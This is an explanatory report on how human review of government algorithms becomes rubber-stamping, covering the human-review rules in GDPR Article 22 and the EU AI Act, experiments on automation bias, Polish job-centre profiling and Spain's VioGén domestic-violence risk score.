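# Rubber-stamp oversight: when officials nominally decide but the algorithm's recommendation stands

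## What human-review rules require and how review becomes a formality

Public bodies in many countries use algorithms to help decide who gets a benefit, a visa or a visit from the police. The software produces a recommendation or a risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to do or suffer something. Many laws allow this provided that a person makes the decision, approves it or can change it, which is called a human-in-the-loop requirement. The requirement protects people only if the official examines the case closely enough to notice when the recommendation is wrong. Approving a recommendation without that examination is rubber-stamping, and it makes the algorithm the de facto decision-maker even though the decision is issued in an official's name.

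Polish job centres, for example, used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles. GISWatch, a yearly report on digital rights, gives the dates as 2014 to 2019. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe how the program worked. It filled in eight of its 24 questions, such as age, sex, education and time out of work, from existing records. A counsellor interviewed the person and ticked preset answers to the other sixteen. The program then scored the answers and assigned a profile, which determined what help the person could apply for. About a third of the unemployed were given the lowest profile, which excluded them from all the regular schemes, and nobody could appeal.

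The counsellor could change the profile but had to justify the change in writing, and the software displayed a warning that it registered every change. Keeping the profile required no explanation. Almost half the counsellors (49.3%) changed a profile at least once, but they changed only 0.58% of all profiles (the override rate) and left 99.42% as they were (the agreement rate).

### Three families of rule

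In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human review of public-sector algorithms. Of these, 23 are laws or bills, eight are official guidance, and ten are manuals, policies and court cases about contested American risk scores. Green sorted the documents by what the human reviewer is supposed to do.

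Twenty laws and bills restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Most are modeled on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" where the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree, with several exceptions. Kenya and Argentina have a comparable default ban. Brazil and Québec allow solely automated decisions but attach protections to them. Twelve of the laws let people ask for a human to review the decision afterwards, which helps only those who know of the right and have the means to use it.

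Article 22's scope depends on the word "solely". Read literally, the word exempts any decision in which a person takes part, so an agency could comply by hiring someone to approve every recommendation. The Polish counsellors' involvement would have been more than enough. Regulators have resisted that reading. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, in guidance that Green quotes, holds that a decision stays within Article 22 if a human has merely "rubber-stamped" it. On this view, a decision is solely automated if it is made without meaningful human involvement, and courts have since had to work out what counts as meaningful.

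Fourteen documents call for human discretion. Canada's directive on automated decisions states that for high-impact federal decisions, "the final decision must be made by a human". Arnold Ventures, which developed a score for judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial, stresses that judges need not follow it. Ten of the fourteen concern American risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare, where developers, agencies and courts present discretion as the safeguard against a mistaken or biased score. These documents allow officials to disagree with the algorithm but leave open whether they have the time or a reason to do so. The Polish system would have satisfied most of the fourteen.

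The last seven documents require "meaningful" human input. Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact government decisions that rest on facial recognition. The Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's joint body of privacy regulators, wanted oversight that was more than "a token gesture". None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely. Green identifies three elements in them: the reviewer has the competence and authority to override, understands how the algorithm reaches its output, and weighs all the relevant information instead of depending on the score. Reviewers also need time to do this. Green doubts that even this standard protects people in practice.

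A long-standing rule of British administrative law forbids officials to "fetter" their discretion, for example by following a departmental policy without considering the case in hand. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, a short guide for the public sector, think that uncritical reliance on an algorithm probably breaches this rule. If they are right, a rubber-stamped decision may be unlawful even where no statute mentions algorithms.

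### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Green counted the draft of the EU's AI Act among the seven documents that call for meaningful review. The final Act is much more specific. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stop it, and "disregard, override or reverse the output". The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" that people may follow the output automatically or trust it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, two competent people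 must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this two-person requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, a large exception for public authorities.

The AI Act requires that reviewers be aware of automation bias, but it does not directly require that the bias be reduced. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also find a mismatch in who carries the duty. The provider controls the screen design and the instructions. The agency that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, controls workload, training and the working environment, and these also affect how far people over-rely on a machine. Article 26(2) obliges deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but the term "automation bias" appears only in the provider's article. Laux and Ruschemeier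 argue that courts could plausibly read the duty into both articles. They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat theirs as a duty to notify, which they could meet with a paragraph in the user manual.

These rules do not bind anyone yet. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, along with Article 26(2). Both will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include most of those that matter to public administration, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators said they postponed the rules because technical standards and national supervisory authorities were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October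 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

The high-risk rules apply to a system already in service only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A welfare office that starts using a scoring tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design therefore has almost three more years to comply.

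### How officials come to rubber-stamp

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to rely on the absence of an alert, despite other available evidence. Researchers documented it in aviation long before it became a concern in welfare offices. Green explains that they distinguish two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice although contrary evidence is available. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. For example, in a benefits office that uses a program to flag suspected fraud, an official would make an error of commission by stopping a payment because of a flag when payslips in the file clear the claimant. A colleague would make an error of omission by paying a plainly forged claim because no flag appeared. Errors of omission are harder to find later because no flag marks the case for review.

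Trust in the machine is the most familiar cause. Zerilli and colleagues, summarising four decades of research, report that this bias sets in as automation improves and the operator has less to do, and that it affects experts as much as novices, often despite rigorous training. An operator who checks a hundred recommendations and finds ninety-nine of them sound has reason to think that checking is mostly wasted effort, and the bad one looks much like the others. Operators can also trust a machine more than its record justifies. Green cites an evaluation of live facial recognition in London, where police officers judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were.

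Yet officials can rubber-stamp a system they do not trust. In their review of research on AI in government, Zerilli and colleagues found cases of officials using an algorithm despite misgivings about it. Caseload is one reason. In 2014 each Polish counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people. In one understaffed office, an interview took about seven minutes and staff processed 60 to 70 people a day, which comes to seven or eight hours of back-to-back interviews. The national average in December 2014 was 5.2 minutes, according to ministry figures, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. In 2015, 69% of interviews lasted four minutes or less. At that speed, a counsellor barely has time to collect the answers, let alone check whether the resulting profile makes sense and write a justification for changing it.

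The other reason is fear of blame. If an official follows a recommendation that turns out to be wrong, both the official and their manager can blame the system, but a mistaken override can be traced to the official alone. Agreeing is therefore safer, even for an official who suspects an error. The Polish software added to this pressure by recording every disagreement and asking for reasons. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska identify the written justification as one cause of the counsellors' reluctance to disagree, because it took time and the ministry could inspect it.

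Zerilli and colleagues report that accountability seems to counteract some of the effects of automation bias, since people with something at stake are less likely to take an output at face value. Officials should therefore not necessarily answer for less. Accountability can also encourage deference, and the two findings are compatible if the effect depends on which decisions officials must justify. Having to justify every decision gives them a reason to look at every case, while having to justify only disagreements gives them a reason to agree. Polish counsellors had to justify only disagreements, as does anyone who must explain a decision only when it departs from the software's advice.

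### What an agreement rate can and cannot show

An agreement rate of 99.42% does not by itself prove rubber-stamping, because a careful reviewer would also accept nearly all the recommendations if nearly all of them were sound. A lower rate does not prove that the review was careful, either.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and an official overrides 50. The agreement rate is 95%. Overriding a wrong recommendation corrects it, while overriding a correct one introduces an error, so the number of wrong final decisions depends on which 50 the official overrides.

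| Recommendations overridden | Errors corrected | Sound recommendations spoiled | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only wrong ones | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 50 at random | 5 (on average) | 45 | 140 |
| Only sound ones | 0 | 50 | 150 |

All three officials have the same agreement rate. Without a human, 100 errors would remain. The official in the top row halves that number, while the official who overrides at random increases it by 40%, because only one recommendation in ten is wrong and so nine in ten of those overrides introduce an error.

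Let E be the number of wrong recommendations, k the number of overrides and c the number of overrides that are right. The official removes c errors and adds k − c new ones, so E + k − 2c remain. Review therefore reduces errors only when more than half of the overrides are right, which here means at least 26 out of 50. Laux and Ruschemeier raise a related worry that the AI Act's measures against automation bias could lead reviewers to discount sound outputs, and that the people whose cases they decide would bear part of the harm.

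Reviewers cannot correct more errors than they make overrides, so a very low override rate shows that they corrected errors in few cases at most. Polish counsellors changed about six profiles in every thousand. If 50 in every thousand had been wrong, at least 44 of those would have stood, even if every change the counsellors made had been correct.

That ceiling covers only formal overrides, but Polish counsellors also influenced the result by choosing which boxes to tick before the program computed anything. The 22 preset reasons for difficulty in finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor entered a homeless person's problem as "too much competition". Another approach was to make sure the person ended up in the lowest profile whatever the score. The program therefore determined less of the outcome than the 99.42% agreement rate suggests. But this influence was hardly the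 safeguard that legislators have in mind, because no legal rule governed the counsellors' choices and job seekers could not see or correct the ticked answers.

The table also depends on knowing which 100 recommendations are wrong, and officials and courts rarely know this. Nobody can look up whether a job seeker had low "employment potential", and the profile makes any later check less reliable because it changes the help the person receives. Laux and Ruschemeier note that in judgments of fairness, the parties may not even agree on the right answer. They add that a single decision will rarely prove automation bias, and that re-running an office's decisions as an experiment would probably cost too much for a lawsuit. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the conditions of review and check time stamps for signs of inattention. A four-minute interview is one condition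 such experts could examine first.

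## Experiments on when people follow a machine's advice

Government records rarely show which recommendations were wrong. In an experiment, researchers decide which recommendations are wrong, so they can count how often people follow those. They can also test whether the advice changes people's decisions by giving some participants none, and whether its source matters by telling others that the same advice came from a human expert.

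### Flight simulators

In the classic experiment on automation bias, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested 80 students on a simulated flight (*Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999). Each student steered with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press a button at 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students also had a computer that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters warned these students that the computer could be wrong, but told them that the gauges and map were always right.

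The computer failed to announce six events and gave a false instruction at six others. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, found that students with the computer overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it overlooked 0.18 (3%). Besides these errors of omission, students with the computer made errors of commission, obeying an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions (65%) although the gauges or the map contradicted them. Only one student obeyed none, and 23% obeyed all six.

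Most of the students followed the computer against instruments they knew to be reliable. They knew it made mistakes and estimated that it was right about 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so excessive faith in it does not explain their choice. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act relies on making reviewers aware that they may trust a system too much, but knowing that the computer made mistakes did not stop most of these students from following it.

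The computer nevertheless improved the students' overall score, from 83.68 correct responses out of 100 to 88.67, because it helped with the 88 events on which it was right. An agency that looked only at average accuracy would count such a system as a success, even though it would harm the people whose cases were among the 12 it got wrong.

Professional pilots did no better in a related simulation. The researchers reminded the pilots of five other signs of an engine fire and then displayed a false fire warning. Aviation Today (2000) reported that virtually all of them shut the engine down, although they said afterwards that the warning alone would not justify doing so. Skitka told the magazine that people like to take shortcuts. She and her colleagues also thought that people put in less effort when they share a task, even with a computer, and that they tend to treat the computer as an authority.

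The student experiment compared a computer's advice with no advice, so it cannot show whether people defer to machines in particular. A human co-pilot who gave false instructions might have misled the students just as often.

### Algorithmic and human advice compared

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants acted as school board members and chose which of three new teachers would not have her contract renewed. They saw a short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. The scores and evaluations always conflicted, because the teacher with the lowest score had a good or mixed evaluation and one of the others had a bad one. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest read that consultants had. Both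 groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the human experts' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

None of the three experiments found automation bias. Among citizens, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance, although even the two samples together could reliably detect only gaps of about five percentage points or more. Civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the human experts.

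The civil servants answered a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had used an algorithm that took nationality into account. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made them wary. As evidence, they note that among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the experts, which is not a significant difference.

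The aviation researchers Skitka and colleagues tested whether people follow a machine against better evidence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc used a narrower test of automation bias, asking whether people follow a machine more than they would follow a person. Skitka's question matters more to someone who has lost a benefit, because an official who defers equally to algorithms and consultants is still not reviewing the case. The Dutch results are also fairly reassuring on that question, since about nine in ten participants did not follow the score. But it is unclear whether those who did follow it made a mistake, because a score with a stated accuracy of 95% is a reasonable basis for doubting a short written evaluation.

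### Advice that matches a stereotype

People may also show selective adherence, following a machine's advice mainly when it matches what they already believe, such as a stereotype. An official who does this overrides some recommendations, so the override rate looks acceptable, but the overrides benefit some groups more than others.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for this in their second and third experiments by changing one surname. The teacher with the lowest score was called El Amrani, a name common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, for some participants and had a typical Dutch name for the others. The analysis covered only participants of Dutch descent.

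The second experiment, with citizens, found selective adherence. Participants followed the low score 12.3% of the time when the teacher had a Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. The evidence is thin, because the difference is significant on the planned one-sided test (p = 0.04) but not on the stricter two-sided test (p = 0.08). Most of the difference came from participants who thought that human experts had produced the score. Their rate rose from 6.2% with the Dutch name to 12.9% with the Moroccan one, compared with a rise from 10.6% to 11.6% among those who thought an algorithm had produced it. The sample was too small to establish that the two groups differed, but these figures give little support to the idea that people feel freer to discriminate when the advice comes from an algorithm.

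The result was reversed in the third experiment, where civil servants followed the low score for 5.0% of the teachers with the Moroccan name and 8.3% of those with a Dutch name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc again consider the scandal the most likely reason, but acknowledge that civil servants on a government-run survey panel may have wanted to appear unprejudiced.

American experiments on pretrial release give clearer evidence of bias, though the participants were members of the public. For *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person read short profiles of 25 real defendants, including their race, and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss the trial or be arrested again if released. One group also saw a risk score that the researchers had built to resemble those used in American courts.

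Both groups judged the same defendants, so Green and Chen could calculate how far the score moved people's estimates. For each defendant, the score's influence is (t − c) / (r − c), where c is the average estimate without the score, t is the average estimate with it, and r is the score. If people estimate a 30% risk without the score, the score is 50%, and people who see it estimate 40%, the influence is 0.5, meaning that the average estimate moved halfway towards the score.

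When the score was higher than people's unaided estimate, it influenced them 25.9% more strongly for Black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to give an estimate above the score when the defendant was Black. The algorithm did not use race. The bias came from how people used the score, so an audit of the algorithm alone would miss it.

Participants who saw the score also made less accurate predictions than the score itself, and the more confident participants tended to do worse. In a second set of experiments, described in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen added loan applications and tried several ways of presenting the score. Almost all of these presentations made predictions more accurate than showing no score, but none got people to rely on the score more when it was right than when it was wrong, and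 racial bias remained with every presentation. In a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Chen added that seeing a score made participants more averse to risk, so a score can change how much risk people will accept as well as how much they think there is.

### Human review of a discriminatory program

Rules that require human review assume that the reviewer will notice and correct a system's discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this assumption with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier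 done timed sums and played a game that measured whether they repaid money. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

One group decided alone, a second had advice from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a program that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The third group's instructions included a warning that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

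Professionals who received the discriminatory program's advice followed it as readily as those who received the fair program's advice. Without advice, the professionals favoured women over otherwise similar men. This preference disappeared with the fair program and became a preference for men with the discriminatory one. The fair program did not remove a bias based on nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues do not call this automation bias, because people often rejected the advice. Even when a program rated one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. They rejected advice partly to suit their own preferences. Those preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three groups, so the programs did not amplify personal prejudice.

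The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. That is a fair reading, though oversight did have an effect. A program deciding alone would have applied its bias toward men every time. The professionals reduced the effect of that bias by disagreeing with the program so often, but they reduced the effect of the fair program's advice just as much.

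### Accuracy of people and machines together

Even if officials do not follow a machine blindly, their review may make decisions less accurate. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

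The effect of combining people with AI depended on which performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision, as human-review rules require.

In one experiment, a program was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the program. That 69% is below the program's own score, so more than half of people's overrides of the program must have been wrong. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the program. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to distrust the machine.

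Legally requiring human review will therefore tend to improve accuracy where officials judge better than the system and reduce it where they judge worse. There are reasons besides accuracy to have a person decide, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept that law or ethics may rule out full automation.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that writes text, and found the same pattern as with older AI. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments had tested the AI alone.

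Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment close to everyday welfare work in *LLMs in social services*. They tested 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food benefits but do not decide their claims. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules. 31 had no help, and 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. Language models generated the suggestions, and experts on the benefit rules checked which were correct. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions each caseworker would see, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

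Caseworkers without chatbot suggestions answered 49% of the questions correctly. Their accuracy was 57% with suggestions from the least accurate chatbots (53–73% correct) and 76% with suggestions from the most accurate (96–100%). These averages don't show what happened when a suggestion was wrong. The results below are for the 35 questions that appeared with a wrong suggestion for at least some caseworkers.

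| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Incorrect suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% |
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |

Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy the most on easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer unaided. Only four questions were easy, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Across all 35 questions, caseworkers with a wrong suggestion scored slightly below the 20 to 25% expected from guessing.

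The same caseworkers also rejected good advice. Even with a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau", meaning that as the chatbot becomes more accurate, the caseworkers' accuracy eventually stops rising as fast. The caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its actual accuracy, and they agreed with it about as often whether it was good or poor. Urging them to trust the chatbot less would have prevented some mistakes and caused others.

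### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the experiments' different comparisons. Caseworkers with a chatbot did better than caseworkers working alone, but worse than they would have done by copying a perfect chatbot. The Dutch experiments compared advice from algorithms with advice from human experts, so they could find no automation bias even if people deferred too much to both.

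How easy the error is to see probably matters too. Dutch participants saw the score and the conflicting evaluation side by side in one small table. The students in the flight simulator had to look at another part of the screen while steering, and the caseworkers had to know the benefit rules well enough to recognise a wrong answer. For a benefits official, an error is usually at least as hard to spot as it was for the caseworkers, because the evidence against a recommendation may be deep in the file or missing from it.

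Participants also differed in how much they had used the system. Over eight sessions of more than eight minutes each, the students worked with a computer that was nearly always right, while each Dutch participant made a single decision with an unfamiliar score. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that officials may defer more as they get used to reliable systems. Professional experience offered little protection, as the pilots showed. Among the caseworkers, who had four years' experience on average, longer service was only weakly associated with better answers.

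No laboratory task reproduces an official's caseload. The caseworkers in Gosciak and colleagues' experiment took a median of 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without, but they had no queue of clients and no targets to meet. Even without those pressures, 37% of them failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions carefully. The researchers kept them in the main results because caseworkers are often distracted at work too. The flight task came closer to real working conditions by making participants do two things at once, and it produced some of the strongest deference. Polish job-centre counsellors, with their heavy caseloads, had far less opportunity to check than most participants in these experiments.

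Blame is even harder to simulate. The Dutch researchers guaranteed anonymity, so civil servants who overrode the score didn't face the accountability they would at work. Real officials may also see their job as serving the organisation. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of what was fair, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

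Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make professional pilots accountable for their performance in a simulator, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, however, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis, and it may mean that conscientious pilots both feel more responsible and check more.

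## Spanish police and the VioGén risk score

Police officers in most of Spain use a risk score while facing long queues of cases and the chance that someone dies after they accept a wrong score, conditions that experiments leave out. The score comes from VioGén, an Interior Ministry program that estimates how likely a woman who has reported her partner or former partner is to suffer violence from him again. It began in 2007 and covers the whole country except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own police forces. By January 2025 it had produced more than 7.1 million assessments of about 831,500 women, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the protocol now in force.

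### From interview to protection

An officer interviews the woman and fills in a form, and should also check her account against witnesses, documents and the man's record. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018), a book published by the ministry, describes a version with 39 yes-or-no indicators. A version introduced in 2019 has 35. The indicators include weapons, threats, jealousy, pregnancy and whether the woman thinks the man could kill her. The program adds up the weights of the indicators the officer marks as present. In version 4.0 of the form, a total of up to 9.353 meant negligible risk and anything above 45.284 meant extreme risk.

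The developers wanted the lowest level to include few women who would be attacked again. Eticas, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, points out in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that the developers also wanted the number of women at each level to match the resources available. A woman's level therefore depends partly on how much protection the police can provide. The table combines the measures that González Álvarez and colleagues list with the distribution of cases that Eticas reports for 2021.

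| Level | Main police measures (2018) | Share of active cases (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Information and safety advice, as for anyone reporting a crime | 45.30% |
| Low | 24-hour contact number, occasional phone calls | 41.82% |
| Medium | Occasional patrols at her home and workplace | 12.02% |
| High | Frequent patrols, pressure to move to a shelter, a request for electronic tracking of the man | 0.83% |
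| Extreme | Permanent guard, close watch on the man's movements | 0.02% |

Officers repeat the assessment within 72 hours when the risk level is extreme and every 60 days when it is low. Since 2019 the program has also estimated the risk of homicide. A high result can automatically raise the woman's risk level, and it alerts the judge and prosecutor.

### Who may change the level

The rules on overriding VioGén's risk level have changed over time. In a 2018 book, González Álvarez and colleagues wrote that the program displayed the level and prompted the officer to agree or disagree. An officer who disagreed could assign the level that seemed right and give reasons. The book mentions no ban on lowering the level.

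Officers sometimes lowered the algorithm's risk rating. del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a September 2020 judgment in which the Audiencia Nacional, a national court, held the ministry liable for failing to protect a woman who had reported her husband. The algorithm had rated her risk as low, and the officers recorded it as negligible without making further inquiries.

According to Eticas, the 2019 protocol let officers raise the risk level but not lower it. The 2025 protocol keeps this restriction and lets officers raise the level only because of signs that the form's indicators do not capture. The Ministerio del Interior nevertheless describes the final decision as the officer's, "in agreement or disagreement" with the program. Officers who think a level is too high cannot lower it directly, but they still decide how to mark each indicator and can redo the first assessment for up to 72 hours,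 until the file goes to court.

### Where the 95% figure comes from

Accounts of VioGén commonly report that officers keep the score in about 95% of cases. A 2024 New York Times investigation, also printed in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, attributed the figure to officials. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) attributes it to "a 2014 study", which González Álvarez and colleagues and Eticas identify as Zurita's. The ministry's book gives the figure as "on the order of" 95%.

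The study is a doctoral thesis by Jorge Zurita Bayona. A year earlier, in *La lucha contra la violencia de género* (2013), he listed his workplace as the ministry office that runs VioGén, so the figure's source had good access to the data but was not independent of the program.

The figure is also at least twelve years old, so it predates version 4.0 of the form, the homicide estimate and the ban on lowering levels. As quoted, it does not separate the levels that officers raised from those they lowered. The officials who spoke to the Times may have had a newer count, but the article gives no date or sample for one. Repetition has since made the figure look better supported than it is. By January 2025, a second Times article, published in The Star as *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), presented it as the newspaper's own finding.

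If the figure is still roughly right, Spanish officers overrule the program almost nine times as often as Polish job-centre counsellors overruled theirs. A new count would not be comparable with the old one, because officers who think a risk level is too high can no longer lower it and would be counted as agreeing.

### Deaths and repeat attacks

The Times analysed a Spanish judicial agency's reports on 98 women whose partners or former partners killed them after a VioGén assessment. The program had rated 55 of them (56%) as negligible or low risk. The ministry would not disclose the scores of all 247 women killed after an assessment since 2007, so it is unclear whether the 98 are typical. According to The Star, the ministry told the Times that such figures give an inaccurate picture of the program, because some of the women were killed more than a year after their first assessment and others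 by a different partner.

Women rated below medium risk made up 83% of active cases in 2024, compared with 56% of the killings in the judicial reports. Women rated medium or higher made up the other 17% of cases and 44% of killings, so they were killed nearly four times as often per case, even though they had more protection. The comparison is rough, because the judicial reports date from 2010 to 2022 and a woman's level changes as officers reassess her. It does suggest that the score identifies many of the more dangerous cases. Even so, more than half of the women killed had been at levels where the police offered little beyond advice and phone calls.

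Killings are too rare to predict well. About 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported violence since 2007 were killed after an assessment. Repeat violence is far more common. According to the ministry, about 8% of women rated negligible and 14% of those rated low reported further harm. The score ranks these two groups correctly, but a risk of about one in twelve is too high to call negligible. The true rates are probably higher, since a woman who is attacked again may not go back to the police.

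According to government figures, repeat attacks have also fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. It is unknown how much of that drop is due to VioGén. Testing this would require a comparison group of women left without the program, which Eticas notes is impossible for legal and ethical reasons.

### How well the score predicts

A 2017 study by Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who helped create VioGén, and his team measured its accuracy as an area under the curve (AUC) of between 0.658 and 0.8, according to AlgorithmWatch. This means that if you randomly chose one woman who was attacked again and one who was not, VioGén would have given the first a higher score between about two-thirds and four-fifths of the time, compared with half the time by chance. Researchers then checked version 4.0 on 7,147 new cases from late 2016, and González Álvarez and colleagues report that its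 performance held up. Both tests may understate VioGén's accuracy, because women with high scores receive protection meant to prevent the attacks it predicts.

Most of this research comes from people who built VioGén or work for the ministry or the police. Eticas offered the ministry a free, confidential audit, but it never took place, so Eticas had to do its own without access to the code or the data. *Three predictive policing approaches in Spain*, a report published by the University of València in 2024, has an annex on the difficulty of obtaining information about VioGén.

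Juanjo Medina, a criminologist who has compared such tools, told AlgorithmWatch in 2020 that VioGén was "among the best things available". Four years later he told the Times that its effectiveness remained unclear. Both statements may well be true, since a program can rank women correctly by risk even if the resulting protection does little to reduce that risk.

If the score is reasonably accurate, officers should usually accept it. An inexperienced officer taking a complaint late at night may well judge the danger less accurately than VioGén does, and the 2020 judgment shows that an override can make matters worse. Officers also supply every answer used to calculate the score, so it already reflects much of what they think. Agreement rates therefore cannot show whether officers are accepting the score for good reason or rubber-stamping it.

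Police agreement with the score is more worrying when officers have not collected the evidence that might contradict it. In January 2022 Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. She told officers near Madrid that he regularly punched and kicked her. A police report noted that she was tired and wanted to end the interview and go home. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and seven weeks later her husband killed her. Neighbours had heard her screams and staff at her children's school had noticed signs of trouble, but they told the Times that the police had not interviewed them. An officer who looked only at the form might have found no reason to raise her risk rating.

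### Why officers seldom change the level

Officers may accept the algorithm's score because they fear blame, but experts interviewed by the Times disagree about whether the system protects them from it. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote an EU report on police responses to violence against women, thinks the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility". Ujué Agudo, who studies how AI influences human decisions, expects the system to get credit for successes and people to be blamed for failing to monitor it when something goes wrong.

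Fear of blame can explain why officers rarely lowered risk levels, but it does little to explain why they rarely raise them. Lowering a level exposes the officer to blame if the woman is then killed, although in the 2020 case the court held the ministry liable. Raising a level carries the least risk of blame for a death, because the woman then has more protection than the program proposed.

Workload is a more likely reason for that. The measures at each level are compulsory, so an officer who raises a woman's risk from low to medium commits colleagues to patrols. The military police in Seville receive about 20 new cases a day, and a police union told the Times, in the article printed by The Star, that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied on the score even more when the pandemic added to their workload, though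 it gives no figures.

Spanish administrative law requires supervision and auditing of decisions that public bodies fully automate. Eticas points out that this rule does not cover VioGén, because an officer takes part, and argues that the law should also require independent audits of highly automated systems like it.

### Judges and the Basque EPV

VioGén's report goes to the judge and prosecutor with the police file, and judges can order protection that the score alone would not trigger. Hemid won a restraining order a few days after her assessment, despite her low rating, but her husband largely ignored the order. When her brother-in-law asked her lawyer for help, the lawyer told him that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score".

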